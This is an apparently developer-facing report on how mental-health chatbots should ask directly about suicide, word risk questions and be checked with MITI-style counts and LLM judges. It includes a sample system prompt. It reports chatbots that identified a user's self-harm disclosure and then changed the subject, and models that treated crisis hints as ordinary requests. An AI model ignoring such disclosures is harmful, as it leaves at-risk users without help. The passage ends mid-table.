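The best-known argument against risk ratings rests on a statistic that NHS England repeats. Of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had assessed four of those five as being at low or no risk when they last saw them. This doesn't quite prove that the ratings are worthless, because most deaths can occur in the low-risk group even when the ratings are informative. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 patients, clinicians rate 95,000 as low risk and 5,000 as high risk. If one in 1,000 of the low group and five in 1,000 of the high group die by suicide, 95 of the 120 deaths (79%) will be in the low group, even though the risk in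 the high group is five times as high.

Two Oxford psychiatrists also dispute the evidence behind NICE's advice. In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) argue that NICE's review included very little evidence and that NICE drew firmer conclusions than that evidence could support.

Even if they are right, the invented example shows why a low rating is a bad reason to withhold help. If software rated every user and showed a crisis line only to those it rated as high risk, then with the numbers above, most of the people who went on to die would never see it. Suicidal thoughts can also change within minutes, so a rating from the start of a conversation may be wrong by the end. Software that detects a possible hint and makes the chatbot ask about it is much easier to defend, although it will raise some false alarms.

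### Whether asking does harm

Some professionals avoid asking about suicide because they fear it will put the idea in someone's head. In *Practitioners' perspective*, a study of cancer-care staff, one participant rejected this belief on a questionnaire but then told the interviewer they worried about giving a patient the idea.

Researchers have looked several times for harm from asking about suicide and have not found it. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled research from 13 articles and found no significant harm from assessing people for suicidal thoughts. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies in which participants answered questions about suicide or saw other material about it. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly afterwards (a standardised difference of 0.13, where 0.2 counts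 as small), and the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower. The fall in suicidal thoughts was nearly twice as large among adolescents as among adults, but that figure compares the same people before and after, and some of them would probably have felt better anyway.

Comparing people who were asked with people who weren't is a better test. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and pooled the eight that allowed this comparison. Asking had no statistically significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-injury or distress. They still want more good randomised trials before the question is considered settled. *Asking About Suicide Doesn't Trigger Suicidal Ideation* (Shaughnessy, 2012) summarises one existing trial for family doctors. In that trial, depressed patients were asked as many as six questions about suicide, and the questions didn't make them more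 likely to feel that life was not worth living.

In the study closest to a chatbot's situation, *Asking preadolescents about suicide* (2026), researchers sent a short suicide screen by text message or email to 194 children aged 8 to 12 for a year, and 192 of them completed it at least once. Children who had already had suicidal thoughts or behaviour got it weekly, and the others got it monthly. The researchers found no evidence that repeated screening increased suicidal thoughts in either group, but they had no unscreened group for comparison.

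Developers have little reason to worry that asking a user directly about suicide once will make them suicidal. There is less evidence that a chatbot can safely ask every night. The evidence also comes from people who were talking to a clinician or had joined a study, so it doesn't rule out that asking does harm when nobody follows up on the answer.

### How the wording invites a no

Linguists who study medical conversations find that every yes/no question favours one answer, and that words such as "any", "ever" and "at all" favour no. When a doctor asks "Not feeling low?", the easy answer is no, whereas "Are you feeling low?" makes yes a little easier.

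In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) examined video recordings of 319 psychiatric outpatient appointments in the UK. The 35 psychiatrists asked about suicidal thoughts 83 times. Their opening question was closed every time, and 62 of the 83 questions (75%) invited the answer "no".

| Wording of the question | Patient said no | Patient said yes | Patient gave a longer account |
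|---|---|---|---|
| Invited a no (62 questions) | 41 (66%) | 6 (10%) | 15 (24%) |
| Invited a yes (21 questions) | 9 (43%) | 8 (38%) | 4 (19%) |

Patients answered no slightly more often than yes to questions worded to invite a yes, which should partly reassure anyone who worries that this wording produces false disclosures. The answer mattered because the psychiatrist moved on to another subject when patients said no.

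Patients who gave longer accounts usually had mixed feelings. One woman, who was crying, said she would sometimes like it all to stop. Her psychiatrist tried again for a yes or no about suicidal thoughts, and she said she didn't really know. The psychiatrist then suggested that she had never done anything to harm herself. She agreed, the psychiatrist said "okay", and they went on to her other symptoms. Her ambivalence was the most important thing she had said, but the psychiatrist's questions allowed only for a yes or no.

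A later study, *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* (McCabe, Bergen and colleagues, 2023), analysed 55 opening questions from 46 recorded assessments in an English emergency department. Every patient had come because of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Forty-six of the questions were closed. Patients disclosed acts, thoughts or plans of self-harm after 8% of the closed questions that invited a no and 65% of those that invited a yes.

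The paper gives the counts behind these percentages as 2 of 26 and 12 of 20, but 12 of 20 is 60%, not 65%. The 12 is probably a slip for 13, which would give 65% and fit the p-value in the text (below 0.0001), whereas 12 of 20 gives about 0.0002. Elsewhere the paper counts 25 questions that invited a no, not 26. These discrepancies don't change the finding much, because the gap is more than 50 percentage points on either count.

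The nine open questions drew longer answers, often with conflicting feelings. McCabe and colleagues recommend wording such as "What are your thoughts about wanting to die?", which suits a patient who has already said that they want to die but would be leading for anyone else.

Questions about the future went badly when clinicians asked patients to predict their own actions. One man said he would like to say no but couldn't guarantee it. When a clinician instead asked a woman whether she was scared she might hurt herself, she said yes at once. NHS England similarly warns about "Can you keep yourself safe?", which makes the patient responsible for the outcome and gives the clinician little information.

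Six of the closed questions also mentioned going home, so patients who wanted to leave could tell which answer would help them do so. If answering yes always brings a telephone number and ends the conversation, chatbot users who want to keep talking could similarly learn to answer no.

### Whether clinicians already suspected the answer

Neither of these studies was an experiment, so the wording of the question may not have caused the difference in patients' answers. Clinicians may ask "Are you feeling suicidal?" when they already suspect self-harm, and "No thoughts of harming yourself?" when they think the patient is fine. In that case, differences between the patients would explain the different answers.

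McCabe's team replies that psychiatrists in the outpatient study were not significantly more likely to use a yes-inviting question with patients who scored higher for suicidal thoughts on a symptom scale. Many psychiatrists also seemed to phrase the question out of habit, since 24 always used wording that invited a no and seven always used wording that invited a yes.

These replies only partly answer the objection. Only 66 patients had symptom scores, and about a quarter of those were in the group with more suicidal thoughts, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Some psychiatrists saw only one patient in the study, so it can't show whether they word the question the same way for different patients. The symptom scale also doesn't measure what a psychiatrist noticed in a patient's face. McCabe and colleagues accept that the choice of wording may reflect an intuitive judgement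 of risk. The objection is stronger for the emergency department, where staff presumably knew why each patient had come.

The strongest evidence that wording has an effect comes from a randomised trial on another subject, which both papers cite. Doctors asked patients whether they had "some other concerns" or "any other concerns". "Some" was significantly better at bringing out concerns that would otherwise have gone unmet. No one knows how much of the gap between 8% and 65% would remain in a similar trial. But changing the wording is easy, so even a smaller effect would be reason enough for a developer to prefer the version that makes it easier to say yes.

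By this analysis, the word "any" in both of 988 Lifeline's required questions wrongly encourages people to answer "no". The effect is mild compared with "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?", and counsellors are free to reword the questions. NHS England suggests an opening that encourages a "yes": "Many people have thoughts about ending their lives. Is this something you've experienced?"

Asking "Are you thinking about suicide?" is consistent with the rule against leading questions. The question doesn't presuppose that the person is suicidal, even if its grammar makes "yes" slightly easier to say.

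### Chatbots that ask and then change the subject

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, compared a chatbot with clinicians at psychiatric intake, the first long interview with a new patient. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. Both the chatbot and the clinicians interviewed the same simulated clients in writing. Each client had a fixed history that included a safety concern, and the researchers set the clients up to say nothing about self-harm unless asked directly and carefully. The comparison covered two cases, with six clinician sessions and ten chatbot runs.

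The chatbot gathered facts well. It drew out 22 of 25 relevant background details, while the clinicians drew out 7 of 18. It identified a safety concern in nine of its ten runs, compared with three of six clinician sessions. But in six runs it moved to another topic without acknowledging the disclosure, and in another it acknowledged the disclosure and then changed the subject. Only two runs contained a real follow-up, and one of those was about earlier episodes, not present risk. In the remaining run, the chatbot asked no safety question.

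In one exchange, the chatbot asked about "any thoughts about wanting to harm yourself or feeling like life isn't worth living". This question contains "any" and asks about two things at once. The simulated client replied "not really", then said that they sometimes got tired of everything but weren't going to do anything. A reader cannot tell which half of the question "not really" answers, but the chatbot next asked about concentration.

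A clinician who got a similar deflection in the same case pursued it for six turns. The clinician asked about hopelessness and passive thoughts of death, and asked again directly when the client said it was hard to explain. In another clinician's session, the client disclosed more after a reflection, that they couldn't fight their way out of the numbness, than after the question before it. The chatbot put a question in every message, so it never offered a reflection on its own.

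Shi and colleagues report that the clinicians obtained useful detail about two of the three concerns they identified, and the chatbot about three of its nine. As a share of all the interviews, the results are about the same, at two of six for the clinicians and three of ten for the chatbot. The clinicians missed half of the concerns, perhaps because they had only 20 minutes and were typing. With numbers this small, one more session could change the comparison. The chatbot also ran on an old model, so the study is more useful for identifying a failure to test for than for estimating how often current chatbots fail.

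*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) is a larger evaluation that covers more models but only single replies. Five language models answered about 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets, and an LLM judge (a language model that scores replies) rated each answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). For a message about suicide, a reply must check for immediate risk to get a 5. A warm reply that encourages the person to seek help but doesn't check gets a 4.

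Most replies did well. For messages about suicidal thoughts, the share of replies given the lowest rating ranged from 0.35% for GPT-5 nano to 6.4% for Grok 4 Fast. For messages about self-harm, it was 1.2% for GPT-5 nano and 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast. GPT-4o mini was rarely harmful, but it often just apologised and suggested seeing a professional, and more than a quarter of its replies about suicide were rated in the middle of the scale. These are all small or fast models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are out of date.

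The kind of mistake the models made may persist. All five had trouble with messages that hinted at danger or asked for information without mentioning a feeling, and they sometimes answered these as ordinary requests. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that models could do this even when they could label the same message as a crisis if asked to classify it. Recognising a hint and acting on it are separate abilities, so developers have to test both. Each test ended after one reply, so the evaluation couldn't detect the failure that Shi and colleagues found, in which the chatbot asks and then moves on.

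### The exception in words

A chatbot has to ask about suicide in response to hints as well as explicit statements. A user may say that there isn't much point any longer, describe themselves as a burden, or ask for information that would be worrying from someone in despair. Nadia's opening, that everything has been too much, is probably not enough, and a chatbot that asked about suicide whenever someone was tired would soon irritate people. If she added that her son would be better off without her, it should ask. The evidence on harm supports asking in doubtful cases, since missing a hint could do far more harm than asking an unnecessary question.

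If the user has already said that they want to die, asking whether they are thinking about suicide would only show that the chatbot had missed what they said. The chatbot can more usefully ask whether they are in danger now. It should also not ask for a promise to stay safe, or put two questions into one.

Danger from another person also calls for a direct question. NICE tells staff who work with people who self-harm to ask about domestic abuse, violence and exploitation as early as possible and, if appropriate, when the person is alone. A chatbot can't see who else is in the room, so it should first ask whether the person can safely write about this.

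How the counsellor responds to the answer matters at least as much as the question. If someone says they are having suicidal thoughts, the 988 Lifeline requires counsellors to assess the person's desire to die, their intent, their capability and whatever is holding them back. If the person has already acted on those thoughts or is about to, the counsellor first works with them on the least invasive way to make them safe, and sends emergency services without consent only as a last resort. The Lifeline also requires a supervisor to be available at all hours. A chatbot usually has no supervisor and nobody to send, so it needs a way to hand the person over to a human who can act, and it mustn't imply that help is coming when it isn't.

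A chatbot also needs to respond when a user answers no. NHS England warns practitioners not to take denial at face value, because shame and fear lead people to hide suicidal thoughts. It is better to leave the subject open, and ask again if something new comes up, than to argue with the user. RCGP tells doctors to give everyone the details of urgent mental health help, even those who don't need it that day, and a chatbot that has had reason to ask about suicide can do the same. It should check that the number works where the user lives, because models commonly gave American contacts even when Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested them outside the United States.

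A developer could put the exception into a system prompt like this:

> If the user says or hints that they may be in danger, or may want to die or hurt themselves, ask about it directly in your next reply, even if you would normally reflect or ask an open question. Acknowledge what they said, then ask one question that names what you are asking about, such as "Are you thinking about suicide?" Don't word it so that "no" is the easier answer. If they have already told you they are thinking about suicide, ask whether they are in danger right now. If they say yes, or their answer is unclear, stay on the subject and find out whether they have done something to hurt themselves today or are about to. If so, urge them to contact emergency services now, and help them reach someone who can be with them. If not, ask an open question about what has been happening, give them a crisis line that works where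 they are, and help them contact a person they trust. Don't rate their risk, and don't end the conversation because they said yes. If they say no, don't argue. Tell them they can come back to it, give them the crisis line anyway, and return to what they were telling you. Ask again if they give you a new reason to.

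## Turning counselling norms into rules that can be checked

The prompt for asking about suicide includes the instruction "Acknowledge what they said". Suppose Nadia writes that her son would be better off without her, and the chatbot replies, "I'm sorry you're going through this. Are you thinking about suicide?" One person might count this as acknowledgement because it is sympathetic, while another might not, because "I'm sorry you're going through this" could be said to any user. As long as both readings are reasonable, the developer can't tell whether the chatbot follows the instruction, or whether a new version follows it more often.

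A checker is a person or program that decides whether a reply obeys a rule. The rules must be clear enough that two people would apply them the same way. This is true even when the checker is software, because a developer can judge its decisions only by comparing them with people's. Researchers on motivational interviewing (MI) needed similarly clear rules to check whether the counsellors in their trials were really practising MI. They developed the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code for this purpose, and a developer can borrow much from it.

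### From "prefer open questions" to a rule

A chatbot might reply to Nadia's opening message with "That sounds exhausting. Is your mother ill? Can you tell me more about last night?" To judge whether this reply follows the rule "prefer open questions", a reader has to make several choices that the rule leaves open.

Anyone checking the rule "prefer open questions" must decide whether to apply it to each sentence, each reply or the whole conversation. "Is your mother ill?" would fail a sentence-by-sentence check, but might pass a check of the whole reply if the reply also invites the user to say more. "Prefer" describes a tendency, so the conversation seems the natural unit. But some developers want live review, in which each reply is checked before the user sees it and rewritten if it fails. This requires a verdict on a single reply, and a reply with one question in it is either 0% or 100%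 open. A workable compromise is to judge each new reply together with the nine before it.

The rule also needs a definition of an open question. Miller and Rollnick's "broad latitude" is fine for teaching, but two people can disagree about how much latitude is broad. It is easier to agree on whether yes, no, a number, a name or a date would be a complete answer. Even then, "yes" is literally a complete answer to "Can you tell me more about last night?", although almost everyone would say more. The definition therefore has to specify whether to classify a question by its literal answer or its expected one.

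Then there is the trigger, the situation in which the rule applies. If Nadia asks for help with a benefits form, the chatbot has to ask for dates and amounts, and open questions would only slow her down. Exceptions cover cases inside that situation where the rule should give way, such as a direct risk question. Last comes the threshold, meaning how many closed questions are too many. With all of these filled in, the rule might read:

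> When the user is talking about their own feelings or circumstances, at least half of the questions in the last ten replies should be open. A question is closed if people would normally answer it with yes, no, a number, a name or a date. The count excludes direct risk questions, requests for permission, and questions about facts needed for a task the user has set.

This rule is much longer than "prefer open questions", and people can still disagree about it. But they will disagree about something specific, such as whether Nadia was talking about her circumstances when she asked about the form, and the developer can settle that by adding an example.

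### How MITI turns a conversation into numbers

*Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) sets out the current version of the code. Coders learn in advance which change the counsellor was working towards. They then listen to a random 20-minute segment of the recorded session and score it in two ways.

Global ratings are overall judgements of the segment on a scale from 1 to 5. Coders start at 3 and move up or down. Two ratings concern technique: how well the counsellor encourages change talk, and how well they avoid dwelling on sustain talk. The other two, partnership and empathy, concern the relationship. Behaviour counts are tallies of ten kinds of remark, including questions, simple and complex reflections, affirmations, persuading and confronting.

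For the counts, coders divide the counsellor's speech into volleys. A volley is everything the counsellor says between one client turn and the next, so it corresponds to a chatbot's reply. Each volley can earn a given code only once. If a counsellor asks four questions in a row, the coder records one, and a string of reflections also counts as one. Coders then combine the tallies and ratings using simple formulas:

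- reflection-to-question ratio = all reflections ÷ all questions
- percentage of complex reflections = complex reflections ÷ all reflections
- technical score = (cultivating change talk + softening sustain talk) ÷ 2
- relational score = (partnership + empathy) ÷ 2

Counting by volley means each reply can add at most one reflection, so a chatbot that ends every reply with a question can't have a ratio of reflections to questions above one to one. To reach two to one, it has to leave at least half of its replies without a question.

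Much of the manual deals with doubtful cases. A coder who can't decide whether a reflection is simple or complex records it as simple, and one who can't tell persuasion from neutral information records information. Moyers and colleagues chose some of these defaults to stop coders from awarding the most valued codes too easily. For example, emphasising a client's freedom to choose is harder than paying a compliment, so a coder has to be surer before recording it. A developer can likewise give every rule a default that avoids the worse mistake. When a message may hint at suicide, the default should be that the chatbot has to ask about it.

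Even with this guidance, coders need practice. Moyers, Martin and colleagues (2010) reported in *Revised Global Scales* that people typically took 40 hours of training to agree reliably when using version 3 of the code. They recommended regular group sessions afterwards to stop coders' standards from drifting. Being a clinician didn't make the training easier, which is encouraging for a developer who can't hire clinicians to check thousands of replies.

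Trained coders agree on some measures much better than on others. In *Proficiency in Motivational Interviewing among Nurses in Child Health Services Following Workshop*, Enö Persson, Bohman and colleagues (2016) used version 3 to assess Swedish nurses. In a check on 23 recordings, agreement was excellent for the percentage of open questions and for the reflection-to-question ratio, but poor for the percentage of complex reflections (.35, where 1 is perfect agreement). Coders can decide whether a counsellor has asked a question more easily than they can decide how much meaning a reflection has added.

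Raters can find it even harder to agree on ratings of a whole session. In *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, a trial of a programme that relied on MI, raters agreed so poorly on the five global ratings that the researchers dropped them and used only the counts. In MITI, the global ratings are meant to catch what the counts miss. Developers will also be tempted to keep only the counts, and those who do will need another way to catch what the counts miss.

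### Why version 4 stopped separating open and closed questions

In version 3, coders recorded open and closed questions separately and calculated the percentage that were open. In version 4, they give every question the same code, whether it is open, closed, evocative or fact-finding.

The version 4 manual doesn't explain the change directly, but its instructions suggest a reason. Coders should consider the nature of the counsellor's questions when they make the global ratings, so a long run of fact-finding questions might lower the score for partnership. On this approach, questions matter for their effect on the conversation, and their form is at best a rough guide to that effect. "Tell me exactly what you drank each day last week" is open in form, but it could easily make a client feel interrogated. Poor agreement between coders is a less likely reason, because the Swedish coders agreed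 well on the percentage of open questions.

The change fits the Dutch studies, in which the direction of a question made a large difference to what clients said next. But it doesn't help with live review, because a partnership rating needs a long stretch of conversation. A developer can reasonably keep measuring the percentage of open questions, since it is easy to calculate and raters agree on it. A low percentage can help reviewers choose which conversations to read, but it is a poor reason to block a particular reply.

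### Thresholds that rest on opinion

Both versions come with two levels of performance. Version 3 calls them beginning proficiency and competency, while version 4 calls them fair and good.

| Measure | Version 3 (beginning / competent) | Version 4 (fair / good) |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, as a share of all questions | 50% / 70% | Not measured |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
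| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 40% / 50% | 40% / 50% |
| MI-adherent remarks, as a share of adherent and non-adherent ones | 90% / 100% | Not measured |
| Global ratings | 3.5 / 4 | Relational 3.5 / 4, technical 3 / 4 |

According to both manuals, these thresholds come from expert opinion and have no validity data behind them. In an appendix to the version 4 manual, however, Moyers and colleagues write that there is enough empirical evidence to keep the thresholds for complex reflections and for the ratio, but they don't cite any there. Magill and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between the ratio and change talk, which is a reason to prefer the more cautious statement.

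The thresholds are also hard to meet. Between 18% and 55% of the 33 nurses in Enö Persson and colleagues' study reached the proficiency level, depending on the measure, after a workshop and nine supervision sessions. A developer who requires 70% open questions and two reflections per question sets a standard that many trained people don't meet, without knowing whether users would benefit.

Version 4 dropped the percentage of MI-adherent remarks because it was not very informative, especially for sessions that contained neither adherent nor non-adherent remarks. Any score calculated by division has this weakness. A chatbot that never asks a question has no reflection-to-question ratio, and a percentage based on a single question means almost nothing. A developer should therefore set a minimum, such as four questions, below which the checker reports only the counts.

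MITI is also designed for conversations in which the counsellor is trying to bring about a specific change in behaviour. Without such a goal, the two technical ratings have nothing to measure. Moyers and colleagues accept that the partnership and empathy ratings and the behaviour counts are informative even without one, so these are the parts to borrow.

### Questions that are hard to classify

Version 3 counts "Can you tell me more about what brings you here today?" as a closed question because it begins with "can", but it counts "Tell me more" as open. A chatbot that always used the first wording would score 0% for open questions and one that always used the second would score 100%, even though a client would answer both in the same way. Moyers and colleagues presumably chose this rule because it is easy to apply consistently. The draft rule for Nadia's conversation would count both wordings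 as open. Either approach is defensible as long as every checker uses the same one and nobody compares percentages based on different approaches.

Software that looks for question marks will miss "Tell me about your week" and "I wonder what that was like for you". It will count "You're angry with her?" as a question, which matches how coders using version 3 treat a reflection with a rising tone.

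A reply can also contain several questions. In version 3, if a counsellor asks an open and a closed question together, the coder records only the open one. This is reasonable for spoken sessions, where people often follow an open question with examples of what they mean. For chatbots, it would create a loophole, because a reply with one open question and five closed ones would score 100%. KDADS's *Motivational Interviewing Ratings*, a guide to rating counsellors from the Kansas Department for Aging and Disability Services, lists compound questions and questions in close succession as signs of lower skill. A rule for chatbots should therefore count every question, including both of those in "Have you been sleeping and eating?", even though they share one question mark.

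Reflections that come just before a question are harder to classify. Version 4 has two examples that look almost identical. In one, the counsellor restates a client's news that their boss has stopped their overtime, then asks what the client makes of it. The coder records both a reflection and a question. In the other, the counsellor says that a client hasn't gone back to the shop where they stole some candy, then asks whether they are avoiding it. The coder records only a question, because the counsellor was just reminding the client of the topic.

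Moyers and colleagues let coders count a separate reflection in the second case if the counsellor paused and the client had a chance to respond. A chatbot can't pause in the middle of a message, so the developer has to decide whether a reflection followed by a question in the same reply counts. It probably should, since otherwise the chatbot would have to send many messages without questions. But it should count only if it restates something from the user's latest message, which rules out most reminders.

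Permission causes a similar problem. Version 4 lets a counsellor ask permission before, during or after giving advice, as long as the two are close together, and permission can last for several minutes. It suggests lowering the partnership rating if the request sounds perfunctory or the client has no time to answer. A chatbot that writes "Would you like some tips? Here are seven" gives the user no time to answer. In text, a simpler rule is that the user must have agreed to advice in an earlier message.

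### Six example rules

The following rules illustrate how a developer might combine these decisions. They are not a published standard, and no one has tested them as a set.

| Subject | Rule | Countable or a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ask at most one question in a reply. Requests such as "Tell me about…" count, and a question with two parts counts as two. | Countable |
| Reflection | Before asking about the user's feelings or circumstances, restate something from their latest message. General sympathy doesn't count. | Countable, except for whether the reflection is accurate |
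| Assumptions | Don't state or take for granted a motive, diagnosis or identity that the user hasn't given. | Judgement |
| Advice | Give advice only if the user has asked for it or agreed to it in an earlier message. Agreement covers one topic. | Countable once checkers agree on what advice is |
| Danger | If the user says or hints that they may be in danger, ask one direct risk question in the next reply. The rules on reflection and advice don't apply to that reply. | Judgement about the hint, countable for the question |
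| Information | If the user asks for information, give a plain answer before any reflection or question. | Countable for the order, judgement for whether the answer is plain |

The rule on assumptions would forbid "You're keeping busy so you don't have to face your son" (a motive), "This sounds like carer burnout" (a diagnosis) and "As a single mother, you have a lot to carry" (an identity, since Nadia hasn't said whether she has a partner). The rule doesn't cover feelings, so the chatbot can still guess at those, as long as it makes clear that it's guessing.

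Checkers should treat any suggestion about what the user could do as advice, even if it is phrased as a question. Version 3 of MITI lists "What about trying to get a ride from a friend?" as advice without permission, and "Have you looked into respite care?" belongs in the same category. Under both versions, someone who asks for advice has already given permission. If Nadia writes, "What should I do about the evenings?", the chatbot shouldn't reply by asking whether she would like suggestions.

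Two rules can apply to the same message, so the developer has to rank the rules. The danger rule comes first, for the reasons given in the discussion of direct risk questions, and because a request for information can itself hint at danger. The information rule comes second. If Nadia asks what a carers' service does, the chatbot should tell her before reflecting anything back. The other four rules rarely conflict with one another.

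The best way to find the remaining gaps is to have two people apply the rules separately to the same 50 replies and compare their verdicts. Where they disagree, the developer can rewrite the rule or add the reply as an example. Both MITI manuals consist largely of such examples. It helps to include bad replies, which may be scarce in a sample from a chatbot that usually replies well. CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a page from the University of New Mexico centre that developed the code, offers coded transcripts of role-played sessions because examples of poor MI are hard to find.

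### Scoring ten replies

An invented user, Marek, tells a chatbot that he lost his job on Monday. In the first version of the conversation, the chatbot sends ten replies. Eight contain one question each, and only two of those questions are open. Four of the ten replies contain a reflection.

The developer then rewrites two closed questions as open ones, changing "Have you told your wife?" to "How have things been at home?" Three more closed questions become reflections. "Was it a shock?" becomes "You'd been there eleven years and they told you by email", which uses two details Marek had mentioned. The developer also adds a reflection to a reply that had contained only a question.

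One closed question stays as it was. When Marek wrote that he couldn't see the point of anything any more, the chatbot asked, "Are you thinking about suicide?"

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 2 | 4 |
| Closed questions | 6 | 1 |
| Reflections | 4 | 8 |
| Percentage of open questions | 2 ÷ 8 = 25% | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 | 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 |

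The first conversation fails on both measures under the version 3 thresholds. The revision is above the higher threshold for open questions and between the two thresholds for the ratio.

A developer who wanted a ratio of two could get it by deleting one question. The most tempting one to delete is the question about suicide, even though it is the most important, because removing it changes the ratio to 8 ÷ 4 = 2 and also raises the percentage of open questions to 100%. Excluding direct risk questions from both formulas, and checking them only under the danger rule, removes this incentive. The revision then scores 100% and 2 with the question still in place.

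The scores are also sensitive to small decisions. If one of the four open questions had begun "Can you tell me", version 3 would count it as closed, and the revision's score would fall from 80% to 60%, below the higher threshold. With five questions, each is worth 20 percentage points, so a developer comparing two versions of a chatbot should add up the counts from many conversations before calculating a percentage.

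### A conversation that passes and still fails

Nadia writes again that her mother moved in a month ago, that everything has been too much since, and that she shouted at her son last night. The chatbot replies, "Your mother moved in a month ago, and everything has been too much." Nadia then says she is up half the night with her mother, and the chatbot replies, "You're up half the night with her."

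Nadia adds that her son has started eating in his room. The chatbot replies, "Your son has started eating in his room. What is that like for you?" She writes that it frightens her, because her own mother used to shout and she used to hide upstairs. The chatbot replies, "It frightens you, because your own mother used to shout." Nadia writes, "I just said that." The chatbot replies, "You just said that. What else is on your mind?" and Nadia closes the chat window.

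The chatbot obeyed all six rules. It never asked more than one question in a reply, and it gave a reflection before each question. It made no assumptions and gave no advice. Nadia didn't hint at danger or ask for information. The conversation contains five reflections and two questions, both open, so the ratio of reflections to questions is 2.5 and the share of open questions is 100%.

The conversation in which a counsellor helped Nadia talk about her childhood and work out what was frightening her gets the same scores on these two measures as the one she gave up on. It seems to have six reflections and three questions, but under MITI's rules two reflections in one reply count as one, and a request for permission to give advice has its own code, which leaves five reflections and two open questions.

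A person would notice the difference at once. KDADS lists redundant or "repetitively simple" reflections as a sign of lower skill, and a MITI coder would rate the chatbot low on empathy. If a rule also required new words, the chatbot could satisfy it with synonyms: "Your mum came to live with you, and it's all been a lot."

This conversation would fall below MITI's threshold for fair practice, which is that 40% of reflections are complex, because none of the chatbot's five reflections is. But requiring complex reflections would push the chatbot to guess, and its guesses could be unkind or wrong.

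Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, tested three chatbots that counsel smokers, with language models playing the smokers. The researchers instructed one chatbot to be persuasive and confrontational, the opposite of motivational interviewing (MI). Even so, 65% of its reflections counted as complex with one kind of simulated client and 68% with another, well above the 50% threshold for good practice. The two chatbots meant to practise MI had reflection-to-question ratios between 0.56 and 0.90, below the threshold for fair practice, although an LLM judge gave them much higher global ratings than the confrontational one. Software did all the scoring, so the exact figures depend on its accuracy.

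Zhu and colleagues warn that a higher ratio or percentage of complex reflections may not always mean better counselling. The count of persuading and confronting did separate the chatbots clearly. The confrontational chatbot averaged between 12 and 19 instances per conversation, and the other two averaged at most 0.2. This is partly circular, since the researchers had told it to persuade and confront. But it suggests that developers can trust a count more when it records something the chatbot should never do, such as giving unrequested advice, than when it records something that is good only in some situations.

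MITI's counts also leave out everything the client says. In Nadia's second conversation, the clearest sign of trouble was her message, "I just said that." To catch parroting, a developer could search for messages like hers and for conversations that users abandon, then have someone read them.

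## How far an automatic checker can be trusted

A popular chatbot sends far more replies than people can read, so software has to do most of the checking. The software makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how the software is used. Miscounting a few open questions hardly changes a monthly average, but when the software checks each reply before it is sent, a single mistake can make the chatbot rewrite a good reply or send a bad one.

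### Pattern matching, classifiers and LLM judges

Pattern matching means searching a reply for fixed features, such as question marks, a telephone number or the words "you must feel". It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same text. It is the right way to check that a reply contains a crisis line's number. It can also count most questions if the developer adds openings such as "Tell me about" to the search.

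Reflections don't have enough fixed wording for a checker to identify them by phrase. For *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues*, Wu, Balloccu and colleagues (2023) collected 133 demonstration conversations from online videos, 110 of good motivational interviewing (MI) and 23 of poor MI. The most common three-word phrase in the good counsellors' reflections was "it sounds like", but it appeared only 78 times in more than a thousand reflections. The phrase can also introduce advice, as in "It sounds like you should see a doctor."

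A trained classifier is a model that has learned from examples labelled by people how to sort remarks. Wu and colleagues trained several and measured their accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The best, built on a small language model called BERT, scored 0.86 for questions and 0.77 for reflections. A simpler model that used only the words in a remark, scored 0.58 and 0.56. The BERT classifiers did about as well on topics they hadn't been trained on, which is useful to a developer whose users may talk about anything. But they processed one remark at a time, so they couldn't detect whether a client had agreed to advice or whether a reflection was accurate.

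To make an LLM judge, a developer writes the rule in ordinary words and gives it to a language model along with the conversation. The developer needs labelled examples only to test the judge. The judge can also take earlier messages into account, but its verdicts depend heavily on the wording of the instructions.

*Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoMISC, which uses a language model to apply the Motivational Interviewing Skills Code (MISC). MISC is older and more detailed than MITI and labels every remark by both speakers. AutoMISC splits each turn into separate remarks, sorts each counsellor remark into one of six broad groups and then picks from 19 specific codes. It chose the right broad group 70% of the time when given only the remark, and 82% of the time when also given the three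 previous turns. More context didn't help.

At first, AutoMISC labelled too many questions as open. The researchers fixed this by telling it to count a question as closed if the grammar allows a yes or no answer, even an unlikely one. That test is stricter than the one in the draft rule for Nadia's conversation, so a developer using that rule would need a different prompt.

### How well people agree

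Developers test a checker by comparing its verdicts with people's, but people also disagree with one another. The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. If 5% of replies break a rule, a checker that passes every reply will match a perfect human coder 95% of the time.

Researchers often report kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For counts and ratings, they use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations rather than between coders.

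Wu and colleagues had ten experienced MI practitioners code the same seven transcripts. The first three rows of the table give kappas, and the last gives intraclass correlations.

| What the coders had to decide | Questions | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the remark contained one | 0.87 | 0.66 |
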